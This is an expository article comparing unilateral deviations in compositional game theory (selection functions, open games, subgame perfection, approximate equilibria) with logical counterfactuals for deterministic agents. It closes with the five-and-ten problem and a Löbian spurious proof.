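# Unilateral deviations in compositional game theory and logical counterfactuals for deterministic agents

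## The question and the terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *unilateral deviation* is a change in one player's strategy while every other player's strategy stays fixed. Game theorists use such changes to test whether a set of strategies is stable. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if a logically false statement were true, for instance if a computer program returned an output other than the one its code produces. Both ideas apply when the player is a program.

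A program receives a description of two options, A and B, and returns A. Its payoff is 1. What would its payoff have been if it had returned B?

The rules of the game give an outcome for every combination of moves, so a game theorist can find the payoff from playing B by keeping the other players' moves fixed and replacing the program's move with B. She doesn't need to know how the program works, and she would do the same if a person or a coin had chosen the move.

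A researcher on *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, interprets the question as one about the program. Given its code and its input, the program provably returns A. "If it had returned B" therefore supposes something as false as a mistake in arithmetic, and we have to specify what else would then be different. Would a second copy of the program, running on the same input, also have returned B? Would a person who had read the code and predicted A have predicted B instead? The rules of the game give a payoff for each combination of outputs and predictions, but they don't specify which combination to consider.

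*Compositional Game Theory*, by Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), takes from computer science the practice of building large systems out of smaller parts and applies it to economic games, using parts called open games. The study of logical counterfactuals grew out of philosophers' disputes about rational choice and out of work, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on what it would mean for an artificial agent to choose well. The two subjects are connected because both need a function that assigns an outcome to every option, including the options nobody takes.

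### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A *strategy* is a player's plan for what she will do in every situation where she may have to move. When all players move once and at the same time, a strategy is a single move. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each player, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a particular player.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing what the other will do. In the version that Ghani and colleagues use, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

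| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **D** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other strategy she has, given what the others are playing. A *Nash equilibrium*, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. We can check a profile by going through its unilateral deviations. At (C, C), either player would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, so that profile is not an equilibrium. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so those two profiles are not equilibria either. At (D, D), either player would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium in the table.

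*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) expresses this step as a function. The rule q turns a pair of moves into an outcome. If the other player defects, the row player's *unilateral map* sends each move x to q(x, D), varying her move while keeping his fixed. Her payoffs under this map are 0 at C and 1 at D. If she in fact defects, she receives only the payoff at D, but the map must also supply the payoff at C because finding a best response requires comparing the two.

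The Nash test holds the other player fixed, which is a choice about which changes to examine. It excludes a joint switch from (D, D) to (C, C), even though that switch would raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 2. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) makes this choice explicit by specifying, as part of a game's description, which groups of players may deviate. Nash equilibrium is the case in which every such group has exactly one member.

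### Deterministic agents, seen from outside and from inside

A *deterministic agent* is an agent whose program and input fix its action, so it does the same thing each time it is run on the same input. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that this class is wider than it looks because it can include agents whose strategies involve chance, as many good strategies do. Two agents with the same decision algorithm might both decide to flip a coin and then act differently because the coins land differently, but the decision to flip was still the algorithm's fixed output. The paper also claims that a good decision process ought to be deterministic. This creates a problem, because weighing an option means considering that one might take it, and a deterministic process will only ever take one option on a given input.

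Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, divide the problem into two parts. The first, availability, is to say which actions count as available to a procedure that is certain to select a particular one. The second, evaluation, is to say what would follow from each action. They set availability aside by assuming a list of actions. To solve the evaluation problem, they then need a way to construct the situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something it doesn't actually do.

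This is not much of a problem for an observer outside the world in question. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He is not part of the game, and he can work out in his head what each sequence of presses would produce. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. Which action she takes is a fact about that environment, and there is only one such fact. The usual way to choose well is to apply *argmax*, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy doesn't, because her environment already includes her and the one action she takes.

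Demski and Garrabrant add that anyone who states a decision problem and then tries different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". They consider making that division most of the work. A game theorist starts with the division already made. The prisoner's dilemma table has a row for C and a row for D whatever the row player consists of, and it would be the same even if someone proved that she would defect.

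### Three kinds of counterfactual

A counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical possibility, usually one that did not come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that nobody ever strikes, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The sentence seems true, but only if we assume that the match would still have been dry and the room would still have had oxygen. We can't keep every other fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out how hard it is to say, without circular reasoning, which facts to keep. The game theorist's rule about the other players' strategies is one answer, stipulated for games. At least three answers are in use outside games.

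A *causal* counterfactual changes an event and its effects but keeps everything else fixed. Striking the match, for example, produces heat and a flame, while the oxygen was there anyway and stays. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the starting conditions together led to an unstruck match, so supposing that it was struck means changing one of them. The usual causal reading keeps the past fixed and supposes that the changed event no longer follows from its causes. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the alternative, in which the laws hold throughout and the background conditions change as little as possible. The paper presents this reading as suited to other tasks, such as diagnosis, and not as a replacement for the causal one.

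An *evidential* counterfactual concerns what one should expect on learning that something has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second, even though the first toss does not influence the second.

Many philosophers would refuse to call an "evidential counterfactual" a counterfactual at all, and an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows why. A sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she picked up the $1, you will suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she in fact took the $100, she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead. Evidential decision theorists nonetheless rank actions by what each would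 be evidence for, while causal decision theorists rank them by what each would bring about. The term "evidential counterfactual" is a convenience for comparing the two approaches.

The third kind is the *logical* counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both work out 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum, so if it had come to something else, both would have been different. Two calculators that merely happen to be pink have no such shared dependence. If the owner of one had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink.

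6288 + 1048 cannot equal anything but 7336, so the "if" here introduces an impossibility. Philosophers call such conditionals *counterpossibles*. According to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles*, the standard theories make all of them vacuously true, meaning true no matter what follows the "then". This would not help a program that returns A, because "if I returned B, I would get a fortune" and "if I returned B, I would get nothing" would both be true.

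In ordinary thinking, people accept some claims about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood and reject others. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give the example that the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, which means roughly that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That claim seems reasonable, and would still seem so after a proof that P and NP differ. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer this consequence to its opposite. The extent of this difficulty is disputed. In an article on the decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, Kocurek argues that counterpossibles are a problem for it only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for human agents but may hold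 for artificial ones.

### Three test cases

The simplest case is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent and its universe are both programs, and the agent has access to the code of both. The universe returns whatever the agent returns, either 5 or 10. The agent should clearly take the $10, but it is hard to find a general procedure by which an agent able to reason about its own code would reach that conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a natural-looking program that provably takes the $5.

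In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, the two players are copies of one deterministic program. They face the payoffs in the table above, they cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is identical. Their moves must match, so (C, D) and (D, C) cannot occur, even though neither move causally affects the other. Soares and Fallenstein cite philosophers who say the program should cooperate and others who say it should defect. They treat this two-player case as a matter for decision theory because they want a procedure that identifies the best action in every setting, including settings where no clear line separates the agent from its surroundings, and game theory does not aim to provide one.

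*Newcomb's problem* has one agent and a predictor. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. The agent stands before a transparent box and an opaque one and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds 1 unit of money. A very accurate predictor has already put 1000 units in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, give the payoffs in these units, which are the traditional dollar amounts in thousands:

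| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 1000 | 0 |
| **Takes two boxes** | 1001 | 1 |

How many boxes should the agent take? Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since.

David Lewis observed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them. In both tables, the lower row pays 1 more than the upper row within each column (3 against 2 and 1 against 0 for the twins, 1001 against 1000 and 1 against 0 for the boxes). But the payoff falls from the top left corner to the bottom right, from 2 to 1 for the twins and from 1000 to 1 for the boxes. A unilateral deviation is a move within a column, but with twins or a perfect predictor, only the top left and bottom right outcomes can occur. The five-and-ten problem has no other player or predictor to hold fixed, so there are no columns to choose between,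 and any problem there comes from the agent's knowledge of its own program.

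## How selection functions and open games test a change of strategy

Fixing one player's move in a two-player game makes the other player's payoff a function of their own move alone. Compositional game theory starts from such functions. Its basic tool, the *selection function*, comes from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs. Around 2010 the computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva used selection functions to compute good play in sequential games. Jules Hedges, Oliva and a group of economists then restated ordinary game theory using selection functions.

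### Judging a move by a whole function

Let X be the set of moves open to a player and R the set of outcomes. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) call any function from X to R a *game context*, since it assigns an outcome to each move. In their example, three judges vote at the same time for contestant A or contestant B, and the majority wins. If the first judge votes A and the third votes B, the second judge's vote decides the contest, so her context sends A to A and B to B. If the other two both vote A, her context sends both A and B to A.

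A selection function takes a context and returns the set of moves that the player finds acceptable in it:

δ : (X → R) → P(X)

Here P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X. The result is a set because several moves can be equally good. Argmax is the standard example, but the definition doesn't require maximising, or even numerical outcomes. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* includes a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine, and a judge who doesn't care which contestant wins so long as she has voted for the winner. In a context p, the judge accepts the moves with p(x) = x, or every move if there are none.

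A selection function has a value at every context, including contexts that a particular game never produces. Under majority rule, for example, no combination of the other judges' votes would make a vote for A elect B and a vote for B elect A. That context could arise if the minority choice won instead. The judge's selection function already covers it, so a modeller can change the voting rule without describing her again.

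The test of a profile uses the unilateral map, now for any number of players. The profile σ[i ↦ x] is σ with only player i's move replaced by x. Player i's context at σ is the function that sends each x to q(σ[i ↦ x]), where q again gives each profile its outcome. A profile σ is a *selection equilibrium* if, for every player i, the move σᵢ belongs to the set that δᵢ returns for player i's context.

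In the prisoner's dilemma, both players use argmax on their own payoffs. The calculation for all four profiles is:

| Profile (row, column) | Row's payoff from C, D | Row accepts | Column's payoff from C, D | Column accepts | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 2, 3 | D | 2, 3 | D | no |
| (C, D) | 0, 1 | D | 2, 3 | D | no |
| (D, C) | 2, 3 | D | 0, 1 | D | no |
| (D, D) | 0, 1 | D | 0, 1 | D | yes |

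Ghani and colleagues record a *best-response relation* as well as the equilibria. The relation pairs each profile σ with the profiles whose entries are all best responses to σ. An equilibrium is a profile that the relation pairs with itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the relation pairs every profile with (D, D).

*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* proves that when every player uses argmax, the selection equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. For players with other selection functions, the test can be stricter than a comparison of outcomes. Suppose all three judges want only to vote for the winner, and they vote A, A and B. A wins however the third judge votes. A test that compared only outcomes would pass her, because the vote she accepts, A, leads to the same outcome as the vote she cast. The selection test fails her because she voted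 B. Its result depends on the whole function from her votes to outcomes.

### The four parts of an open game

Selection functions work well when everyone moves at once. When one game follows another, the first player's context depends on what happens later, and selection functions don't supply that context. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, gives this as the reason for moving to open games, in which the later game computes the earlier player's context.

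An open game has type (X, S) → (Y, R). X contains the observations its players can make and Y contains the moves. R contains the outcomes that its players care about, and S contains values that the game passes back to whatever came before it. Ghani and colleagues define it by four parts:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles;
- a play function P : Σ × X → Y, which runs a strategy profile on an observation and gives a move;
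- a coplay function C : Σ × X × R → S, which computes the value to pass back;
- a best-response function B : X × (Y → R) → Rel(Σ), which gives a best-response relation on Σ for every possible situation of the game.

The authors explain coplay, the least familiar part, with a bottle of champagne. If you buy the bottle yourself, your choice is directly connected to what you get. If you give money to a friend who knows about champagne, he observes the amount, buys something from a shop you haven't specified, and hands you a bottle. His coplay function describes how he hands something back to you. The value he returns, which they call *coutility*, becomes your utility.

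A *context* for an open game is a pair (x, k). The observation x records what has happened so far. The function k : Y → R, called the *continuation*, gives the outcome that would follow from each move. The term comes from computer science, where it means what the rest of a program will do with a value once the current part has computed it. In *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory*, Hedges, Shprits and colleagues (2016) regard the continuation as the key to building games from parts, since one function can contain any amount of complexity, including the choices of other players whose strategies are fixed.

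People who work on open games already describe this as counterfactual reasoning. In *Bayesian open games*, Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019) use the words "counterfactual" and "teleological" for the flow of payoffs from later stages back to earlier ones. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes an open game as choosing with the help of "some counterfactual reasoning about how the environment might react". In both cases, the reasoning consists of evaluating k at moves the player does not make.

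A *decision* is an open game with one player and one choice. Its strategies are the functions from observations to moves, and its coplay function passes nothing back. For a player who maximises utility, the best-response rule is:

σ′ is a best response to σ in the context (x, k) exactly when σ′(x) ∈ argmax k

The current strategy σ does not appear on the right-hand side. Ghani and colleagues explain that σ stands for what all the *other* players are doing, and a one-player game has no others. The test therefore compares the values of k at all the moves in Y, and the move the player will actually make has no special status among them.

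The rule also does not depend on what σ′ would do after any observation other than x. This is harmless for a single decision, because the player has observed x, but it matters once a second player's move depends on a first player's.

Open games can be drawn as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry values between them. The wires for X and Y run forwards in time, and those for R and S run backwards. An early player's payoff depends on how the game ends, so the wire carrying it leaves the payoff function at the end and bends back to her. Ghani and colleagues allow wires to bend only this way, and they relate this restriction to the difference in game theory between looking forward and looking back.

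### Joining games side by side and end to end

Two rules of composition build larger games. Both take a profile for the whole game and work out a separate context for each part.

For simultaneous play, let G₁ and G₂ be open games with observations x₁ and x₂, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be their current strategies. If k is the continuation for the two games together, then the continuation for G₁ alone is:

k₁(y₁) = the first component of k(y₁, P_G₂(σ₂, x₂))

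The rule for G₂ is the same with the two games swapped. The second game's move, P_G₂(σ₂, x₂), doesn't depend on y₁, so it stays the same whichever move we try for the first game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both games are decisions without observations, and k is the payoff table. If the column player defects, k₁ gives 0 at C and 1 at D, as in the last row of the calculation above. Ghani and colleagues state a theorem that, for any number of players, joining maximising decisions this way gives the ordinary best-response relation, and so the ordinary Nash equilibria.

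Ghani writes the two-player case as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, where ⊗ is simultaneous composition. On this account, Nash equilibrium is a derived notion that results when two maximisers each face a context in which the other's move is constant. The pair is not itself a maximiser, because a single agent who controlled both moves in the prisoner's dilemma and wanted the best joint result would choose (C, C).

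For sequential play, the moves of a first game G are the observations of a second game H. Let σ be the strategy in G and τ the strategy in H, and let (x, k) be the context for the two together. The test for H uses the observation that G really produces, P_G(σ, x), and leaves k as it is. The test for G keeps x but needs a new continuation, because G's outcomes now depend on H:

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y)))

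We can read the formula from the inside out. If G made the move y, H would observe y and, following τ, make the move P_H(τ, y). The outer continuation k assigns an outcome to that move, and H's coplay function turns the outcome into the value returned to G. Doing this for every y defines a function, and G's players test their strategies against it. *Bayesian open games* informally calls this a *local context*, meaning how the surroundings appear to one part when the other plays a given strategy.

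The strategy τ is constant in this formula, but the move P_H(τ, y) can vary with y. "Holding the other player fixed" therefore means fixing that player's rule for responding, whereas in a table of simultaneous moves it means fixing their move. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma move one after the other, and the second player's strategy is to copy the first player's move. For the first player, k′(C) is 2 and k′(D) is 1, so her best response is to cooperate, even though D has the higher payoff within each column of the table. Her deviation is still unilateral because the second player's strategy does not change.

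The profile "cooperate, copy" is not an equilibrium, because a second player who has seen C would get 3 from defecting and only 2 from copying.

The twins in the twin prisoner's dilemma also make matching moves, but neither observes the other, so the simultaneous rule applies and k₁ holds the twin's move constant. For the twin's move to vary with y, the model would need either an extra wire, which would misdescribe what the twin can see, or a different *deviation map*, the rule for how the whole profile changes when one player's choice changes. The same problem arises with a predictor who knows the player's program but never observes her move.

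### A threat that nothing tests

An entry game shows what the sequential rule checks. One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent firm either accommodates it or fights it with a price war. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights.

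Let G be the entrant's decision. Let H contain the incumbent and the payoff rule, with a coplay function that returns the entrant's payoff. The incumbent's strategy τ is the reply it would make to entry. Nothing comes after H, so k is trivial and k′ gives the entrant's payoff from each move, given τ. The payoff from staying out is 0. The payoff from entering is 1 if τ is "accommodate" and −1 if τ is "fight".

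| Entrant's move, incumbent's strategy | Entrant's payoff from out, in | Entrant passes? | Incumbent's payoff from accommodate, fight | Incumbent passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in, accommodate | 0, 1 | yes | 1, −1 | yes |
| in, fight | 0, −1 | no | 1, −1 | no |
| out, accommodate | 0, 1 | no | 2, 2 | yes |
| out, fight | 0, −1 | yes | 2, 2 | yes |

Two profiles pass for both firms: "in, accommodate" and "out, fight". In the second, the entrant stays out because k′ gives −1 for entering, since the incumbent's strategy is to fight. But the rule tests the incumbent's strategy only at the observation the entrant actually produces, "out". There the incumbent gets 2 whatever it planned to do about entry, so fighting counts as a best response. The −1 that keeps the entrant out therefore depends on a part of the incumbent's strategy that the incumbent's own test doesn't constrain.

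The value of −1 for entering is correct if the incumbent would carry out its strategy. It might not, because after entry it would lose 2 by fighting instead of accommodating. The Nash test evaluates payoffs with the incumbent's strategy held fixed and does not check whether that strategy is credible.

The usual remedy is *subgame perfection*. A subgame is a self-contained part of the game tree, such as everything that follows entry, and a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a profile that gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges (2017) considers each player's deviations from the moves that the profile produces for a Nash equilibrium, and from every possible sequence of earlier moves for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so "fight" fails and only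 "in, accommodate" remains.

Testing H after every y, instead of only after P_G(σ, x), looks like a small change in the language of open games, but it was hard to fit into the algebra. In his 2016 doctoral thesis, Hedges tried a modified sequential rule, but it didn't combine properly with simultaneous composition, which string diagrams require. Other versions do build in subgame perfection. The equilibrium function in the introduction for economists by Hedges, Shprits and colleagues returns subgame-perfect equilibria. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) puts the requirement into one of the parts instead of into the sequential rule. In its market entry game, two firms choose in turn whether to enter, and the part that represents the second firm accepts only subgame-perfect strategies. In the expected equilibrium, the first firm enters, and the second firm's strategy is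 to do the opposite of whatever the first did.

*Morphisms of open games* keeps the Nash rule and adds a way to pick out the subgame-perfect solutions afterwards. Its market entry game is slightly larger than the one above, because after entry both firms choose at the same time whether to fight or accommodate. The paper first solves the part after entry, where both firms accommodate and the entrant gets 3, and then uses that 3 to solve the entrant's first decision. Only the subgame-perfect equilibrium can be built from solutions of the parts in this way. The whole game has two other Nash equilibria, and in both the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight.

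According to Hedges, the composition rules build in Nash equilibrium because the players in each part "act as though they know which strategies will be played" in the other. The entrant's calculation uses τ, but the rules include no explanation of how the entrant could know τ or why it should believe it. This is a substantial assumption about the other players, but it doesn't require the entrant to know or suppose anything about how its own decision comes about.

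### Why the continuation covers every move

The case for handling unchosen moves this way rests on the type of the continuation, which is a function from Y to R and so has a value at every element of Y. Once a modeller has supplied this function, it gives the entrant's payoff from entering, whether the entrant is certain to enter, certain not to, or undecided. Each hypothetical move is an input to the function, so the modeller needs no further theory of hypothetical situations.

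Composing open games requires these values. When the entrant stays out, the test of its strategy still uses k′(in), and H has to supply that number. If H gave a payoff only for the move the entrant actually makes, the test for G would have nothing to compare that payoff with, and the composite game would have no best-response relation. So one component has to pass the outcomes of unchosen moves to another.

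This also makes the parts reusable. Hedges, Shprits and colleagues compare a component of a game to a fluid pump, which an engineer can replace with any other pump of the same power and flow rate. A modeller could replace the incumbent with a whole industry and its regulator without changing the entrant's side of the model, as long as the replacement took "in" or "out" as input and returned a payoff for each. Ghani and colleagues sketch a game in which a monopolist sets the price of tyres, and two rival car makers see the price and then simultaneously choose how much to produce. To test a price, we combine both car makers' strategies into one function from prices to the monopolist's profit.

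They also show that the construction agrees with the older theory for games in which the players move in a fixed order and observe all earlier moves. In these games, composing the decisions one at a time gives the ordinary best-response relation. The construction adds a way to build this relation from the game's parts.

The continuation also doesn't need a probability for the player's own move, because the move is an argument of the function. This remains true when chance enters the model, although the mathematics becomes harder. Bolt and colleagues found that they couldn't simply replace the functions in an open game with random processes. The rule for composing play and coplay functions has to copy values, and the proof that it works requires the forward processes to respect copying, which only deterministic ones do.

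Their solution changes the context to include a set Θ of states that the players can't observe, a joint probability distribution over Θ and the observations X, and a function that takes a state in Θ and a move in Y to a probability distribution over outcomes. The player's move is still an input to this function, so even a move she makes with probability zero has a definite distribution of outcomes.

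All of this depends on someone supplying the payoff rule and the wiring. Ghani and colleagues give an example showing that the hypothetical payoffs are contained only in the open parts. A *closed* game, which has no surroundings, consists only of a set of strategy profiles and a best-response relation. The closed prisoner's dilemma has four profiles, and the best response is always (D, D). A game in which a single player chooses the largest of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 also has four strategies, and the best response is always 4. The simplest version of the theory treats games as equal when their strategies and best responses match up, so these are the same game. Ghani and colleagues describe this as a technical consequence of that version, and a more elaborate one avoids it. Still, neither the payoffs nor the number of players can be recovered from the closed game, so finding the payoff from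 a deviation requires going back to the open parts.

### Equilibria that are only approximately right

Modellers rarely know payoffs exactly. Ghani extends the theory to approximate equilibria by allowing for errors in the continuation k, which assigns a value to each move. For a tolerance ε and a selection function δ, a move is ε-acceptable in k if δ accepts it in some continuation k* that differs from k by at most ε at every move. The values at unchosen moves can change along with the value at the chosen one.

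The traditional definition says that a move is ε-optimal if its payoff is within ε of the best available. This agrees with Ghani's definition up to a factor of two. At (C, C) in the prisoner's dilemma, the row player gets 2 from cooperating and could get 3 from defecting, so her payoff is 1 below the best. But raising the payoff from cooperating by ½ and lowering the payoff from defecting by ½ makes them equal, so in Ghani's sense C is acceptable with tolerance ½. In general, any move that is acceptable with tolerance ε is within 2ε of the best. Conversely, any move within ε of the best is acceptable with tolerance ε, provided that we can always tell whether two moves are the same, as we can when there are finitely many.

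Does approximation respect the way a game is put together? For simultaneous play it does, under the same condition on moves. If each player's move is ε-acceptable in her own context, then a single adjusted payoff function for the whole game, within ε of the original, makes the profile an exact equilibrium. At (C, C), the row player needs payoffs of 2.5 at both (C, C) and (D, C), and the column player needs 2.5 at both (C, C) and (C, D). The adjusted table is:

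| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) |
| **D** | (2.5, 0) | (1, 1) |

No entry is more than ½ away from its original value, and (C, C) is now a Nash equilibrium, though only because each player is indifferent to deviating. The two adjustments can't conflict because unilateral deviations keep the row player in one column and the column player in one row. These meet only at (C, C), where the adjustments apply to different players' payoffs. Ghani had not expected the result to hold exactly, since an approximation to a structured game may not keep its structure.

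For sequential play, only one direction of this holds. If adjusting the outer continuation k by at most ε makes a profile an equilibrium of the composite game, then each part is in approximate equilibrium with the same tolerance, provided that coplay functions don't magnify differences between the values they pass back. Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable, and the entry game above is a counterexample. Consider the profile "out, accommodate" with a tolerance of ½. The entrant gets 0 from staying out and could get 1 from entering, so staying out is acceptable with tolerance ½ when we test the entrant's decision separately. The incumbent's decision is also acceptable. But in the composite game, the payoffs are inside H's coplay function and the outer continuation is trivial, so there is nothing outside the game to adjust, and the profile is not an approximate equilibrium at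 any tolerance.

Ghani also uses the tolerance to measure how far apart two selection functions are. The distance between them is the smallest ε at which every move acceptable under either one is ε-acceptable under the other. If a modeller replaces each part of a simultaneous game with one at most ε away, the whole game changes by at most ε. In a sequential game the error can grow from one stage to the next, but Ghani reports that the growth is bounded, so a modeller can allow for it in advance.

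## Why a deterministic agent that knows its own program cannot test its options the same way

In an open game, the modeller gives the player a continuation, a function that specifies what follows from each move. An embedded agent must construct such a function itself, from what it knows about a world that includes it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the usual tools for this, conditional probability and logical implication, can both fail when an agent can work out what it will do.

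Their example of an agent without this difficulty is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Each program takes a series of actions as input and returns observations and rewards, so AIXI can work out what any environment would return for any actions, much as a player evaluates k at each move. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent knows its world completely, but the universe program U() takes no input and returns a single number, so argmax has no function to maximize.

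### Zero probabilities and false antecedents

One way to get a function out of such a world is to ask what payoff to expect given each action. The probability of B given A is:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. It then assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, and also to taking the $10 and receiving 10, so the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0, which is undefined. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program returns on a given input. An agent that knows its own code and obeys the theory is therefore certain of its action. Open games avoid the problem because they treat the player's move as an input.

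The other way is to look for true statements of the form "if I take the $10, I get y". In ordinary mathematical logic, "A → B" is a *material conditional*, which is false only when A is true and B is false. If the agent in fact takes the $5, the statement about the $10 is true for every y, so the true conditionals don't determine what taking the $10 is worth.

This can cause problems even while the agent is still deliberating and doesn't yet know which antecedent is false, as Demski and Garrabrant's example shows.

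### How an agent proves its way to the $5

The agent is a program A, which does the following:

1. For a set time, look for proofs of sentences of the form (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y), where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The universe is a program U:

1. If A() = 10, return 10.
2. If A() = 5, return 5.

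Each program can refer to the other's code, and A can refer to its own. They do this through *quining*, a standard technique for writing programs that contain their own description.

The agent looks sensible. It takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better, and the $5 isn't better. The obvious theorem, which follows from reading U, has x = 5 and y = 10, and it has no effect at line 2. Three other sentences would make the agent return 5. Whether each is true depends on what the agent does:

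| x (for taking 5) | y (for taking 10) | True if the agent returns 5? | True if the agent returns 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | yes | no |
| 10 | 0 | no | no |
| 10 | 5 | no | no |

Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5, because then "A() = 10" is false and the second half of P holds automatically. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P, so a proof of P would make P true. That doesn't yet show that a proof exists.

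*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that one does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA proves φ. Since numbers can encode proofs, there is also a sentence of arithmetic, □φ, which expresses that a PA proof of φ exists. The theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

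By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ only means that φ is true if PA proves it.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ, "if this sentence is provable, then φ", which PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because ψ has a proof, and so it proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out within PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. PA therefore proves ψ and, by the first step, φ.

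For the five-and-ten agent, the steps are:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent's search would reach.
2. Then line 2 of the agent's program makes it return 5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove □P → P.
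6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. With enough time the agent finds the proof, and it takes the $5.

The agent's search is finite, whereas □ in Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a bounded version of the theorem that Andrew Critch published in 2019. Roughly, if a proof system can verify that a statement is true whenever it has a proof within some length limit, then such a proof exists, provided the limit is large enough. Critch's derivation relied on four assumptions about how efficiently the system handles proofs, and the 2026 paper replaces one of them with a weaker condition, which it proves. Levine's survey lists how large the limit must be as an open problem. Demski and Garrabrant's claim is therefore about agents that search for long enough, and an agent of the same design that stopped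 searching too soon would take the $10 by default.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof*. Outside proof-based settings, they use the term *spurious counterfactuals* for counterfactuals that give an action a low value only because the agent never takes it. The proof is valid and P is true, but the agent makes a mistake when it uses a true material conditional to estimate what the $10 is worth. A longer search doesn't correct this mistake, because it still includes the proof. Experience doesn't correct it either, because the agent takes the $5, receives 5, and observes nothing that conflicts with P.

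### The default action and the order of the search

The agent's program treats its two actions differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Suppose we swap the roles, so that the agent takes the $10 if it finds a proof with y greater than x and otherwise takes the $5. It then finds the obvious theorem, with x = 5 and y = 10, and takes the $10. Both agents face the same payoffs, so the second chooses correctly only because of how its program happens to be arranged.

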